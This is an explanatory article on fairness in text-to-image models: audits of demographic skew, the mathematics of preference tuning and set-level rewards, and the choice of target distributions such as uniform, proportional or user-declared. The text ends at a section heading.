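# Fairness objectives for image generators: equal group frequencies and alignment to user preferences

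## What does an image generator decide when the prompt does not say who to depict?

A text-to-image model produces an image from a written prompt. Examples include Stable Diffusion, a family of models that anyone can download, and the image tools inside ChatGPT and Gemini. People use them for advertising, stock photography, teaching material and social media, and many of the resulting pictures contain people. For several years, researchers have been counting how often different groups appear to be depicted and debating how often they should be. The fairness objectives in this debate are goals for the mix of people that a model depicts over many images.

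The debate is mainly about prompts that researchers call underspecified. For example, "a doctor" gives an occupation but no gender, race or age. A photorealistic picture can't leave these details out, because the doctor has to have a face, and viewers will judge gender, skin tone and rough age from it.

### One prompt, many images

Running the same prompt twice normally gives two different pictures because each run is partly random. A prompt *c* fixes a probability distribution *p*(*x* | *c*) over all possible images *x*, and each run draws one image from it. The group frequency of women, for example, is the share of images, over many runs of one prompt, in which the depicted person appears to be a woman. It equals the total probability that *p*(*x* | *c*) gives to such images. When a prompt does not specify gender, each draw from this distribution determines it, so pictures of doctors can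 be mostly male even if nobody wrote a rule about doctors.

Where chance enters depends on the model's design. Developers train a diffusion model by adding random noise to images and teaching the model to remove it. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at each of a few dozen steps, guided by the prompt. Different starting noise leads to a different picture. An autoregressive model builds the image as a sequence of small units called tokens, much as a chatbot builds a sentence. At each position, it computes probabilities for the next token, given the prompt and the tokens so far, and draws one. Stable Diffusion and OpenAI's DALL·E 3 are diffusion models. OpenAI switched to an autoregressive model for GPT-4o's image generator, according to its safety report *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025).

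A product can also process the prompt before it reaches the image model. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a "thinking mode" in which a reasoning step develops a basic prompt into a worked-out image. If such a step expanded "a doctor" into "a doctor in her fifties", it would settle the gender before the image model ran. How often users see each gender would then depend on the language model doing the expansion as well as on the image model.

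### Why no single image shows the skew

*PopAlign* (Li, Singh and Grover, 2024) is a paper on training models to even out group frequencies. It reports that SDXL, a Stable Diffusion model from 2023, showed women in six of 100 images generated for the prompt "doctor" and in none for "engineer".

Nothing is wrong with the picture of any one of the other 94 doctors. Plenty of doctors are men, and a model that drew women exactly half the time would still draw a man the other half. One male doctor is therefore very weak evidence of a skew, since a model that draws men 94% of the time is less than twice as likely to produce him as a model with an even split. The skew is a property of the distribution, so it takes repeated draws to see it. A model with an even split would produce six or fewer women in 100 draws only about once in 10<sup>21</sup> attempts.

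Zero women among 100 generated engineers is compatible with a true frequency of up to about 3%. Gupta and Brown (2026) later tested four Stable Diffusion models in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, and all four produced engineers who were 96 to 97% male, so the earlier count of zero probably slightly exaggerated a real imbalance.

### What recent audits found

The SDXL counts are now out of date, but auditors still use the same method. They generate many images per prompt, then run an attribute classifier, a program that labels the apparent gender, race, age or skin tone of the person depicted.

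When a prompt names an occupation but not a gender, image generators still mostly depict men. Gupta and Brown's audit covered 20 occupations, with five phrasings of each prompt, and found that 76.4% of 8,000 images showed men. Programmers were 97 to 100% male. Nurses were 58 to 65% female, though women make up 87% of American nurses. Across ten occupations in which women have historically predominated, 57.6% of the images showed men. The share of men did not fall steadily with newer models. It was 77.0% in Stable Diffusion 1.5, 77.3% in version 2.1, 81.0% in SDXL and 70.1% in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium depicted roughly equal numbers of men and women as teachers and social workers, where earlier models had depicted mostly men, but its share of male pilots rose to 98%.

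In OpenAI's own tests, too, prompts such as "a doctor" or "a happy person" produced mostly men, 86% with DALL·E 3 and 79% with the GPT-4o generator. OpenAI also sampled each prompt 20 times. With the GPT-4o generator, 46% of prompts gave more than one apparent gender, so for more than half, all 20 images showed the same apparent gender. OpenAI's later card for Images 2.0 and its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* report how often unsafe images get through but give no comparable demographic figures.

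In *Exposing Blindspots* (2025), images of CEOs, developers and police officers were mostly male, images of nurses, hairdressers and librarians were mostly female, and only teachers were near parity. The audit used just ten images per occupation and model. *BAFIS* (2026) compared several models' images with German labour statistics and found that German prompts produced no more gender skew than exists in the workforce, while English prompts produced more skew than German ones. *BAFIS* also found an almost equal gender distribution for DALL·E 3, which had produced 86% men in OpenAI's test. Both DALL·E 3 results can be right, because an average over many prompts depends on which prompts are included, and male-heavy and female-heavy occupations cancel out.

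When the prompt doesn't mention an occupation, the direction of the skew depends heavily on the model. In *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026) generated 1,000 portraits of "a person" with each of eight openly available models, four Western and four Chinese. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) ran a similar prompt 400 times on each of two commercial models, Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and GPT Image 1.5, as they stood in January 2026. The table combines the two audits.

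| Model | Women among images of "a person" |
|---|---|
| Proteus V0.3 | 3.0% |
| Qwen-Image | 12.7% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 17.2% |
| FLUX-Schnell | 36.0% |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 36.2% |
| Kolors | 46.2% |
| Wan2.1 | 47.2% |
| Hunyuan-DiT | 82.2% |
| SANA 1.5 | 95.1% |
| Gemini Flash 2.5 Image | 99.0% |

Race and age vary less. Both commercial models produced about 96% white faces, and in six of the eight open models, more than 80% of the faces looked between 20 and 39 years old. Hunyuan-DiT was an exception on race, with about 90% Asian faces.

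Combinations of traits can be rarer than we would expect from the frequency of each trait. In the portraits from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, 97.4% of the people looked young, 17.2% looked female and 13.9% looked Black. If these traits varied independently, young Black women would have made up 2.3% of the images, but they made up 0.6%.

Small changes in wording can shift the gender mix considerably. GPT Image 1.5 produced 99.2% men for "a human being" and 72.5% women for "someone", though most English speakers would treat the two phrases as interchangeable here. Gemini Flash 2.5 Image stayed above 86% women for all four phrasings that Balestri tried. The prompt's language also matters for at least some models. Kolors produced 46.2% women with an English prompt but 0.3% with a Chinese prompt with no gender marker, while three other Chinese models showed no such shift.

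Words that describe a mood or a character also affect who is depicted. Wei and colleagues added six emotions to their portrait prompt and measured how far each one shifted the mix of gender, race and age from that of the neutral prompt. Their measure amounts to the share of faces that would have to change category to restore the neutral mix, averaged over models and the three attributes. "Happy" shifted the mix least, at 17%, and "angry" most, at 48%. With "angry", the share of faces that looked 40 to 59 years old rose from 7.5% to 53.8%. With "disgusted", the share of white faces rose from 49.0% to 81.4%. All four negative emotions produced more male faces, even sadness and fear, which human stereotypes associate more with women. So the models linked unpleasant emotions in general to older, whiter and more male faces, rather than reproducing the human stereotype for each emotion.

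Other adjectives have similar effects. *HoloFair* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that SDXL has a nearly even gender split for neutral portrait prompts, scoring 0.997 on a scale where 1 is perfectly even, but drops to 0.469 when the person is "aggressive". The same model drew six women among 100 doctors, so an even split for "a person" is weak evidence of an even split when the prompt adds a role. In somewhat older models, *INFELM* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found mostly men for "a convict", mostly women for "a cashier" and mostly light skin for "a pleasant person".

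### Where the skew comes from

The skew in whom these models depict probably comes from their training data. Developers train the models on very large collections of captioned images, many from the public internet, and a model that learns to imitate a collection also learns its proportions. If most pictures captioned "engineer" show men, most generated engineers will be men. The same applies to subtler associations. Wei and colleagues cite earlier analyses of LAION-5B, a large public collection of captioned images, which found that emotion words in captions are associated with particular genders and races, and that these associations predict a substantial part of the skew in diffusion models. Outsiders have not examined the training data of closed commercial models, or of the Chinese models in that audit, in comparable depth, so the explanation is an inference for those models.

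Imitation can't fully explain what a model depicts, because two models can respond very differently to a change of phrasing. The text component, which turns the prompt into the numbers that steer image generation, is partly responsible. "Someone" and "a human being" become different numbers, with different learned associations. The Kolors result suggests that something similar happens across languages, though nobody has traced the exact mechanism.

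Sampling settings also affect who is depicted. Many diffusion models use guidance. At each step the model makes one prediction with the prompt and one without it, and the program exaggerates the difference by an adjustable factor. Li and colleagues describe guidance as trading diversity for image quality. Raising the factor favours pictures that fit the prompt in a typical way, so where the typical engineer is a man, the few women may become fewer still. Gupta and Brown's percentages describe the models under default settings, with the factor at 7.5 throughout. Many users change these settings, and Gupta and Brown warn that doing so can change the demographic mix substantially.

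Later training can add skew. Jin and colleagues found that two versions of RealisticVision, a model made by further training Stable Diffusion on a smaller set of photorealistic pictures, were generally more skewed than the Stable Diffusion base models.

### What is at stake, and two objectives

Writers on algorithmic fairness distinguish two kinds of harm. Allocative harm occurs when a system unfairly gives members of one group less of something valuable, such as jobs or loans. Representational harm lies in how a system portrays a group. The complaint about an image generator that draws only male engineers is representational, because the generator does not decide who gets hired. Critics argue that its pictures, repeated at scale, reinforce a stereotype about who does this work, or present one group as the norm and everyone else as an exception that the user has to ask for.

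The distinction affects what fairness can mean here. A lender makes decisions about real applicants, so one can later check who repaid and compare error rates between groups. The prompt "a doctor" has no correct gender to check an image against, so Wei and colleagues set aside the usual criteria for fair classification and compare whole distributions. The audits also count pictures and do not measure how much the images change what viewers believe. One kind of harm can also lead to the other, for instance when developers use synthetic faces to train other systems, which may then make decisions about real people.

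Counting who appears in generated images measures the demographic mix but does not determine what it should be. OpenAI says its own figures do not imply a single correct balance. Two competing objectives specify what the images should show. Under group balance, demographic groups should appear equally often over many images from the same underspecified prompt, so with two gender categories, half of the doctors should be women. Under preference alignment, the images should match what people say they prefer, whether those people are users, raters recruited by a developer, or a community.

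## How does equalising groups differ from aligning to preferences?

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On Fairness of Unified Multimodal Large Language Model for Image Generation*, distinguish group balance from the goal of existing preference methods. Those methods push a model toward "user-specified" preferences, such as polite text over rude text, and succeed in that example when rude text becomes rare. Their own goal is balance across two genders and four racial groups, so that no group is rare.

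The mathematics supports this contrast. The phrase "user-specified" is less helpful because it suggests that preferences come from users and balance does not, and neither is always true.

### From choices to a tuned model

Preference alignment usually begins with people looking at two outputs for the same prompt and picking one. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns such choices into scores. It assumes that every image *x* has a reward *r*(*c*, *x*) for the prompt *c*, and that people usually, though not always, choose the image with the higher reward:

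P(*x*<sub>1</sub> chosen over *x*<sub>2</sub> | *c*) = exp *r*(*c*, *x*<sub>1</sub>) / [exp *r*(*c*, *x*<sub>1</sub>) + exp *r*(*c*, *x*<sub>2</sub>)] = σ(*r*(*c*, *x*<sub>1</sub>) − *r*(*c*, *x*<sub>2</sub>))

The function σ(*a*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*a*</sup>) converts the difference between two images' rewards into the probability that people choose one over the other. If the rewards are equal, people choose each image half the time. If they differ by 0.22, people choose the image with the higher reward about 55% of the time, and if they differ by 2.2, about 90%. Only the difference matters, so adding 5 to the reward of every image for a prompt doesn't change the probabilities. A reward model is a network that developers train to assign these rewards, by adjusting it until the formula makes the recorded choices as probable as possible.

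The developer then tunes the image model to earn high rewards. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, state the usual objective for language models, and it has the same form for images:

maximise E<sub>*x*∼*p*</sub>[*r*(*c*, *x*)] − β KL(*p* ‖ *p*<sub>0</sub>)

Here *p*<sub>0</sub> and *p* are the model's distributions over images before and after tuning. The first term is the average reward of images drawn from *p*. KL(*p* ‖ *p*<sub>0</sub>), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(*p*(*x* | *c*)/*p*<sub>0</sub>(*x* | *c*)) over those same images. It is zero when tuning has changed nothing and grows as the two distributions separate. The developer chooses β, which sets how strongly the objective penalises moving away from the original model. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for this penalty. A reward model is accurate only on outputs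 similar to those it learned from, and without the penalty the tuned model may collapse onto a few high-scoring outputs.

This objective has an exact solution that takes only a few lines to derive. Fix the prompt and drop *c* from the notation. Multiply each image's original probability by exp(reward/β) and rescale:

*p*<sub>r</sub>(*x*) = *p*<sub>0</sub>(*x*) exp(*r*(*x*)/β) / *Z*, where *Z* = Σ<sub>*x*</sub> *p*<sub>0</sub>(*x*) exp(*r*(*x*)/β)

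*Z* only makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives *r*(*x*) = β log(*p*<sub>r</sub>(*x*)/*p*<sub>0</sub>(*x*)) + β log *Z*. If we put this in place of *r*(*x*) in the objective, the terms in *p*<sub>0</sub> cancel and leave

β log *Z* − β KL(*p* ‖ *p*<sub>r</sub>)

The first term does not depend on *p*. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the objective has exactly one maximiser, *p* = *p*<sub>r</sub>. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) proves this in a more general form and notes that physicists call *p*<sub>r</sub> the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives it with Lagrange multipliers and describes tuning as "exponentially tilting" the original model. Tuning moves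 probability toward images with high rewards, but each image's original probability remains a factor in its new one.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, does without a separate reward model. The rearranged formula expresses an image's reward through its tuned and original probabilities. The awkward term β log *Z* is the same for both images in a pair, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula takes the difference. That leaves a loss in the image model's own probabilities:

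*L*<sub>DPO</sub> = −E[log σ(β log(*p*(*x*<sub>w</sub> | *c*)/*p*<sub>0</sub>(*x*<sub>w</sub> | *c*)) − β log(*p*(*x*<sub>l</sub> | *c*)/*p*<sub>0</sub>(*x*<sub>l</sub> | *c*)))]

*x*<sub>w</sub> is the image that the person chose, *x*<sub>l</sub> is the one they rejected, and E averages over the recorded pairs. Lowering the loss widens the gap between the two images' probabilities, each measured relative to its original value. If people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula and there are enough of them, DPO has the same target as reward tuning, the tilted distribution. As Li and colleagues explain, many denoising paths lead to the same finished image, which makes its probability impractical to compute, so diffusion models need an adapted loss that uses the probabilities of individual denoising steps.

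### A model that starts at 90/10

Suppose a model depicts a man in 90% of its images of doctors and a woman in 10%, so the odds of a man are 9 to 1. Suppose also that the reward depends only on gender. Tuning multiplies each image's probability by exp(reward/β), so it multiplies these odds by exp(gap/β), where the gap is the reward for an image of a man minus the reward for an image of a woman.

With equal rewards, the factor is exp(0) = 1 and the mix stays at 90/10. With β = 0.1 and a reward gap of 0.22, the factor is exp(2.2), or about 9. If the gap favours women, the odds fall from 9:1 to about 1:1, and the model depicts each gender about half the time. If it favours men, the odds rise to about 81:1, a mix of about 99/1.

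So raters who don't care about the doctor's gender leave the model's existing skew in place. But even a weak preference can have a very large effect, since we would infer a gap of 0.22 from raters who pick the man 55% of the time. The effect depends on β. With β = 1, the same preference would move the mix only to 92/8, while with no penalty the model would draw only men. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this kind of collapse to the goal of maximising average reward, which the KL penalty merely opposes.

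Real rewards also vary within each group, which complicates the meaning of "equal rewards". Tuning multiplies a group's share by the average of exp(reward/β) over its images, so the images with the highest rewards count heavily. Suppose rewards are normally distributed with the same average for men and women, but a standard deviation of 0.10 for men and 0.15 for women. With β = 0.1, the mix of men and women moves from 90/10 to about 83/17, even though neither gender is preferred on average. A reward for good lighting or a friendly expression could shift the mix in the same way if those features are more common in one group's images.

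The word "preference" has two meanings in this debate. In DPO, having no preference between two images means that tuning changes both probabilities by the same factor. When Liu and colleagues ask for equal preference across groups, they mean that the model should be equally likely to generate each group. Their balanced preference loss leaves out the original model *p*<sub>0</sub> and penalises unequal odds of generating images from different groups.

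### Why a fixed score per image cannot aim for balance

The bonus of 0.22 that brought women to 50% is β times the logarithm of the starting odds, or 0.1 × ln 9, so the same bonus misses the target in a model with a different starting skew. A dataset in which the woman wins every comparison wouldn't help either, because widening the gap between the preferred and rejected images always lowers the DPO loss, even after the share of women passes 50%.

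Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation*, score sets of images instead. Their score, in its simplest form, is the number of groups that appear at least once in a set of *k* images. If group *d* has frequency *q*<sub>*d*</sub>, the expected score is

Σ<sub>*d*</sub> [1 − (1 − *q*<sub>*d*</sub>)<sup>*k*</sup>]

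When *k* = 1, every set contains one image and so covers exactly one group, which means a 90/10 model scores as well as a 50/50 model. For any larger *k*, they prove that only equal frequencies maximise the average number of groups covered. With two genders and sets of two images, a 90/10 model covers 1.18 genders on average and a 50/50 model covers 1.5.

The table compares the two kinds of reward on models with different starting points, using the objective with its KL penalty and β = 0.1. One reward is a fixed bonus of 0.22 for each image of a woman. The other gives 1 to every pair of one woman and one man. For sets of two, this is equivalent to Onoda and colleagues' score, since any pair covers at least one gender. A model that depicts women with frequency *q* produces a mixed pair with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*), and the penalty applies to both images.

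| Share of women before tuning | After a bonus of 0.22 per image of a woman | After a reward of 1 per mixed pair |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 22% | 36% |
| 10% | 50% | 41% |
| 40% | 86% | 48% |
| 60% | 93% | 52% |

The bonus produces 50% women only in the model whose odds were used to set its size. It makes the model that started at 40% women draw almost only women, even though that model and the one that started at 60% were the closest to balance. The reward for mixed pairs moves every model toward 50% and never past it, but the KL penalty keeps the models from reaching 50%.

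Onoda and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation. They trained a simple program to choose among nine categories, starting from very unequal frequencies. Scoring outputs one at a time left the imbalance unchanged, while scoring sets of four or more made the frequencies nearly equal.

*Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) proves a related result without a KL penalty. For some goals that concern a whole distribution, such as maximum entropy (spreading probability as evenly as possible), no fixed reward has the same solutions. If a fixed reward ranks one outcome highest, always producing that outcome is optimal. If it ranks all outcomes equally, every mix is optimal, not just the even one. The paper's remedy is a reward that changes with the current distribution.

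Developers can still score images one at a time if they calculate the scores from the model's own frequencies. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020) do this for language models in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*. They distinguish pointwise requirements, such as every text being about sport, from distributional ones, such as half of the texts mentioning a female character. They look for the distribution that meets the requirements while staying as close as possible to the original model. For the 50% requirement, the solution has the tilted form *p*<sub>0</sub>(*x*) exp(λφ(*x*)), up to rescaling, where φ(*x*) is 1 if the text mentions a female character and 0 otherwise. To find λ, they sample texts from the original model, weight them by exp(λφ(*x*)), and adjust λ until the weighted share of texts mentioning a female character reaches 50%. For the 90/10 doctors, λ would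 be ln 9, or 2.2, which is the 0.22 bonus divided by β.

Other methods recalculate the reward during training. In Fair-GRPO, the training method that Chen and colleagues propose, an image of a woman earns a bonus while women are rare in the current batch and no bonus once the groups are even. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* divides each outcome's reward by the probability that the model currently gives it. People's taste in pictures doesn't change with the model's output in this way, since someone who likes a portrait of a woman has no reason to like it less because the model now produces more portraits of women for other people.

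### What "user-specified" can mean

A developer who says that a model follows user preferences may mean that it follows the pooled choices of many people. *Pick-a-Pic* (2023) is a dataset of such choices, with over 500,000 examples and 35,000 distinct prompts, logged from a web app where users generated images and clicked on the one they liked better. The users didn't specify a standard, such as a demographic mix, so anyone who trains a reward model on the data infers one from their clicks.

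Pooling also hides disagreement. Suppose 55% of users always choose the male doctor and 45% always choose the female one. The pooled data would look the same if every user chose the male doctor 55% of the time, so with β = 0.1 the 90/10 model again ends up near 99/1. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) describes an alternative, distributional pluralism, in which the model's outputs match the spread of answers in a target population. For these users, that would be a 55/45 mix.

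*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) shows that fitting one reward to people with different preferences amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option a point for each rival a voter ranks below it. The strength of a voter's preferences therefore barely affects the result. In the paper's example of a chatbot for students, preference learning gave too little weight to the low-income minority who cared a lot about Pell Grants, a form of US federal student aid. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that every preference-learning objective contains a collective decision rule. A developer who pools ratings is therefore using a voting rule, perhaps without realising it.

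"User-specified" can also refer to criteria that a community states in words. For *LIVS*, Mushkani, Nayak and colleagues (2025) worked with 30 community organisations in Montreal on images of public spaces. Participants proposed 634 concepts and merged them into six criteria, including safety, accessibility and diversity. They then compared pairs of images on these criteria, and a majority vote decided the single label that DPO needs for each pair. Outsiders can read and dispute written criteria more directly than click data, but the vote still combines the preferences of people who disagree. "Diversity" partly meant the representation of different demographic groups, which a single image can achieve only if it shows several people, as a picture of a busy square does and a portrait of one doctor does not.

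Aligning to preferences, in the most literal sense, means giving one user what they say they want. In *Who Defines Fairness?*, Nizam and Davis (2026) let a user choose a target distribution, such as equal shares of several skin tones, before the system generates anything. Anyone can then compare the output with that target.

Personalised reward models also serve one user at a time, but they infer that user's preferences instead of asking. *Personalize at Test Time* (Bai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes each image by 50 scores, derived from about 500 visual attributes such as art style, colour palette and mood. It then estimates how much weight a user gives to each score by fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to that user's past choices. For *Pick-a-Pic* users with 31 to 60 recorded choices, personal weights correctly predicted 77% of new choices, compared with 69% for weights shared by all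 users. Pooling evidently loses information about what individuals like. But the data are still choices between single images, which don't show what mix of people a user would want over a hundred images.

### What people judge, and who sets the standard

Liu and colleagues' contrast combines the question of whether a standard applies to a single image or a set of images with the question of who chooses the standard. In their examples, users judge single images and researchers set a goal for the whole distribution, but other combinations exist.

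Communities can judge sets of images, for instance. In *Investigating Disability Representations in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), people with various disabilities assessed a collection of generated images. The images often showed disabled people as wheelchair users, as sad or lonely, and with little variety in gender, age and race. Much of this criticism, like the criticism that generated doctors are mostly male, only makes sense for a collection. *Is What You Ask For What You Get?* (2024) extended a focus-group study by counting objects in the images, and found a wheelchair in nearly 100% of those for "a person with a disability".

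Developers also judge single images, as OpenAI does when it checks generated pictures against its safety policy. Raters can also judge sets of images. Li and colleagues propose asking people which of two sets they prefer for the same prompt.

| Who sets the standard | One image | A set of images |
|---|---|---|
| Developer or researcher | OpenAI's safety policy | Equal group frequencies, as in Liu and colleagues |
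| Raters | Clicks in *Pick-a-Pic* | Choices between two sets, as Li and colleagues propose |
| Community | Six criteria for public spaces, in Mushkani and colleagues | Disabled participants' criticism of a collection |
| Individual user | Personal reward model, in Bai and colleagues | Declared target, in Nizam and Davis |

### Is balance just another preference?

Someone who wants equal numbers of men and women has a preference, so it may seem wrong to contrast balance with preferences at all. As a point about the mathematics, this objection is correct. Li and colleagues apply the Bradley-Terry formula to sets:

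P(*X*<sub>1</sub> chosen over *X*<sub>2</sub> | *c*) = σ(*r*(*c*, *X*<sub>1</sub>) − *r*(*c*, *X*<sub>2</sub>))

Here *X*<sub>1</sub> and *X*<sub>2</sub> are sets with the same number of images, and *r* now scores a whole set. The reward objective and the DPO loss still apply. A preference between sets can also be stable. In the earlier table, the reward for mixed pairs was the same for every model, and it moved all of them toward balance.

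Despite the objection, it still matters whether people judge single images or sets. If a set's reward is the sum of fixed scores for its images, tuning tilts the model exactly as before, and the final mix again depends on where the model started. A reward can favour balance only if the value of one image depends on the others in the set. People's preferences can work this way too. Someone might not care whether a single picture of a doctor shows a man or a woman, but still dislike a page of 20 male doctors. Those attitudes are consistent, but a dataset of choices between single images would record only the indifference, and tuning on it would leave a model with a 90/10 split unchanged.

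It also matters whose preference it is. Li and colleagues' formula describes human choices, but the researchers' own rule determined which image sets counted as preferred in their training data. After an automatic check that the images matched their prompts, the rule favoured sets from prompts that named a gender or race over sets from the neutral prompt. The preference is therefore a standard set by the developers. A preference about sets also need not favour equality. Nizam and Davis let users declare an unequal target, and they say explicitly that their system does not prevent biased targets.

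It is also hard to ground balance in users' own preferences because most users never see the full set of images being balanced. A person who asks a perfectly balanced model for four pictures of a doctor will get four of the same gender one time in eight, so independent draws won't give them two men and two women every time. The equal frequencies appear only over many requests, most of them from other people. Wanting equal frequencies is therefore partly a view about what other people should see. It may be a good view, but a record of which single images people clicked on is unlikely to show it.

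## Which distributions have been defined as fair?

To judge whether a model's mix of people is unfair, an auditor needs a target distribution, which is the set of group frequencies that the images are meant to match. Researchers have proposed several targets, and a model that matches one usually won't match the others.

### Four kinds of target

Suppose an attribute has *K* categories, and let *q*<sub>*i*</sub> be the share of images that should show group *i*. The shares add up to 1.

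Group balance uses a uniform target, *q*<sub>*i*</sub> = 1/*K* for each of the *K* groups. *EquiSteer* (2026), a method for steering image generators, targets 50% women and 20% for each of five racial classes.

Friedrich, Brack and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Diffusion*, base the uniform target on statistical parity, a criterion from research on classification. Applied to pictures of firefighters, it requires that P(firefighter | woman) = P(firefighter | man). By Bayes' rule, this holds when women's share of the firefighters equals their share of people across all the images. Parity alone therefore requires only the same mix in every occupation, and a model that drew 70% women for every prompt would satisfy it. A 50/50 target also requires the assumption that men and women should be equally common overall. Few people would object to this assumption for gender, since about half of all people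 are women, but it is a substantial one for race, because racial groups are rarely equal in size.

A proportional target copies a reference population. If *N*<sub>*i*</sub> of its *N* members belong to group *i*, then *q*<sub>*i*</sub> = *N*<sub>*i*</sub>/*N*.

Substantive equality means deliberately showing an under-represented group more often than the currently dominant one. With two groups, *q* must be above 1/2 for the group now in the minority, but someone still has to choose the exact value. Richter, Krügel and Uhl (2026), in *Users prefer generative AI to reflect real over idealized gender proportions*, illustrate three of the targets with ten pictures of CEOs, which include one woman under a proportional target, five under a uniform one and ten under substantive equality. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that over-representation could be temporary, for instance in advertisements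 that draw attention to discrimination. In their review of earlier work, Richter and colleagues found that writers discuss substantive equality mostly as a political measure, while studies that measure bias use proportional or uniform targets and rarely justify the choice.

A declared target is any distribution that a user chooses openly, so that others can check the outputs against it. It may match one of the other targets or none of them. Nizam and Davis claim only that people can see and dispute a declared target, not that it is correct. *FairGen* (2025) steers a model toward any mix it is given, but doesn't define which mix is fair because that may depend on the use.

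### One hundred CEOs, several verdicts

Suppose a model produces 100 images for the prompt "a CEO" and 20 of them show women. Under a uniform target, 50 should show women, so there are 30 too few. A proportional target would match the share of women among real CEOs, so the number depends on which CEOs we count.

Women lead 56 (11.2%) of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue (Fortune, 2026). They lead 34 (6.8%) of the Global 500, which ranks companies from all countries, according to an August article in Fortune (2026). American labour statistics use a much broader category, "chief executives & legislators", which includes about 1.5 million people. Data USA's *Chief executives & legislators* reports that women made up 29.6% of this category in 2024.

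| Target | Women expected in 100 images | Verdict on 20 women |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 50 | 30 too few |
| Proportional, Global 500 in 2026 | 7 | 13 too many |
| Proportional, Fortune 500 in 2026 | 11 | 9 too many |
| Proportional, US chief executives and legislators in 2024 | 30 | 10 too few |
| Substantive equality | More than 50 | At least 31 too few |
| Declared target of 30% women | 30 | 10 too few |
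| Declared target of 20% women | 20 | Exact match |

So two auditors could both say they are comparing the model with reality, yet one would report too many women and the other too few. Chance is unlikely to explain either gap. A model whose true frequency was 11.2% would produce 20 or more women in 100 images less than 1% of the time, and a model at 29.6% would produce 20 or fewer about 2% of the time.

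A target also needs a tolerance before a generator can pass or fail. Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*, call a goal without a tolerance "target fairness" and a goal with one "threshold fairness". Their survey found that many studies measure the distance to an ideal without setting a tolerance. One exception they cite found that only 8 of 43 occupations came within five percentage points of American workforce statistics. Friedrich and colleagues treat anything from 46% to 54% as fair. The choice of tolerance can decide the result. If a user declared a target of 25% women, our 20% would pass with a tolerance of five points and fail with four.

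### What a proportional target leaves open

A proportional target sounds like the most factual option, but someone has to choose the facts. The choice of occupation category matters even for ordinary words. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed people by detailed occupation, sex, race, and Hispanic or Latino ethnicity*, women were 25.9% of American surgeons in 2025 and 41.7% of "other physicians", and the prompt "a doctor" could mean either. "A teacher" is worse:

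| Type of teacher | Women, US, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Preschool and kindergarten | 97.1% |
| Elementary and middle school | 79.2% |
| Secondary school | 56.5% |
| University and other postsecondary | 52.3% |

A model that drew equal numbers of male and female teachers would come close to the actual proportions for university teachers but be far off for kindergarten teachers. Pooling all types of teacher would give a single percentage, but it would mostly reflect elementary and middle school teachers, the largest category. The same table gives no percentages for small occupations, including actors and economists.

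Race adds a further difficulty because official categories can overlap, so their shares may not add up to 100%. The shares of American lawyers who are white, Black, Asian, and Hispanic or Latino add up to 107%, because Hispanic people can belong to any race and the bureau counts them both as Hispanic and under their race. Anyone building a target has to decide how to categorize them. The table also lists gender and race separately, so it doesn't give the share of lawyers who are Black women. A target for combinations of traits would need more detailed data or an assumption that the traits are independent.

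A target based on workforce data depends on the year of the data, because the workforce changes. Women led 7.4% of Fortune 500 companies in 2020 and 11.2% in 2026, so a target set in 2020 would now be out of date. Even official figures may not be strictly comparable across years. The Bureau of Labor Statistics gives this warning about its 2025 averages, because a government shutdown prevented it from collecting data that October.

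Another choice is which region's statistics to use. Friedrich and colleagues mention using occupation statistics from the user's country, so users in different countries could get different mixes for the same prompt. Nizam and Davis let the user choose between American and worldwide figures, with worldwide figures as the default where they exist. Their system has a language model look up the figures and record its sources, so the user can at least see which reference it used.

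Nizam and Davis instruct the language model to return no data and a confidence of zero for prompts that name no occupation, such as "a happy person". The system then defaults to a uniform target of about 16.7% for each of the six skin types on the Fitzpatrick scale, a classification from dermatology, unless the user sets another target. The general population could also serve as the reference, but the target would again depend on the region chosen. Most happy people would be Asian under a worldwide reference and white under an American one.

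The fallback also involves a mismatch in units, because labour statistics use racial categories while Nizam and Davis measure skin tone in the finished images. They chose skin tone because they don't think race can be reliably read from appearance. Race and skin tone don't correspond one to one, so they can compute an exact error only for targets stated in skin tones. For a target copied from workforce statistics, they can show only that skin tones moved in the expected direction.

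Jung, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Group Proportional Representation for Text-to-Image Models*, don't fix a reference distribution in their mathematical definition, and they describe choosing one as a main challenge. The reference can depend on the prompt, so "a 2022 FIFA World Cup athlete" calls for men only. They list the United Nations, the World Bank and Eurostat as possible sources, but also suggest FairFace, a dataset balanced by race, gender and age. With FairFace as the reference, "proportional representation" means matching a nearly uniform mix, so readers can't always infer the target distribution from a criterion's name.

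### Fairness when there is an original to recover

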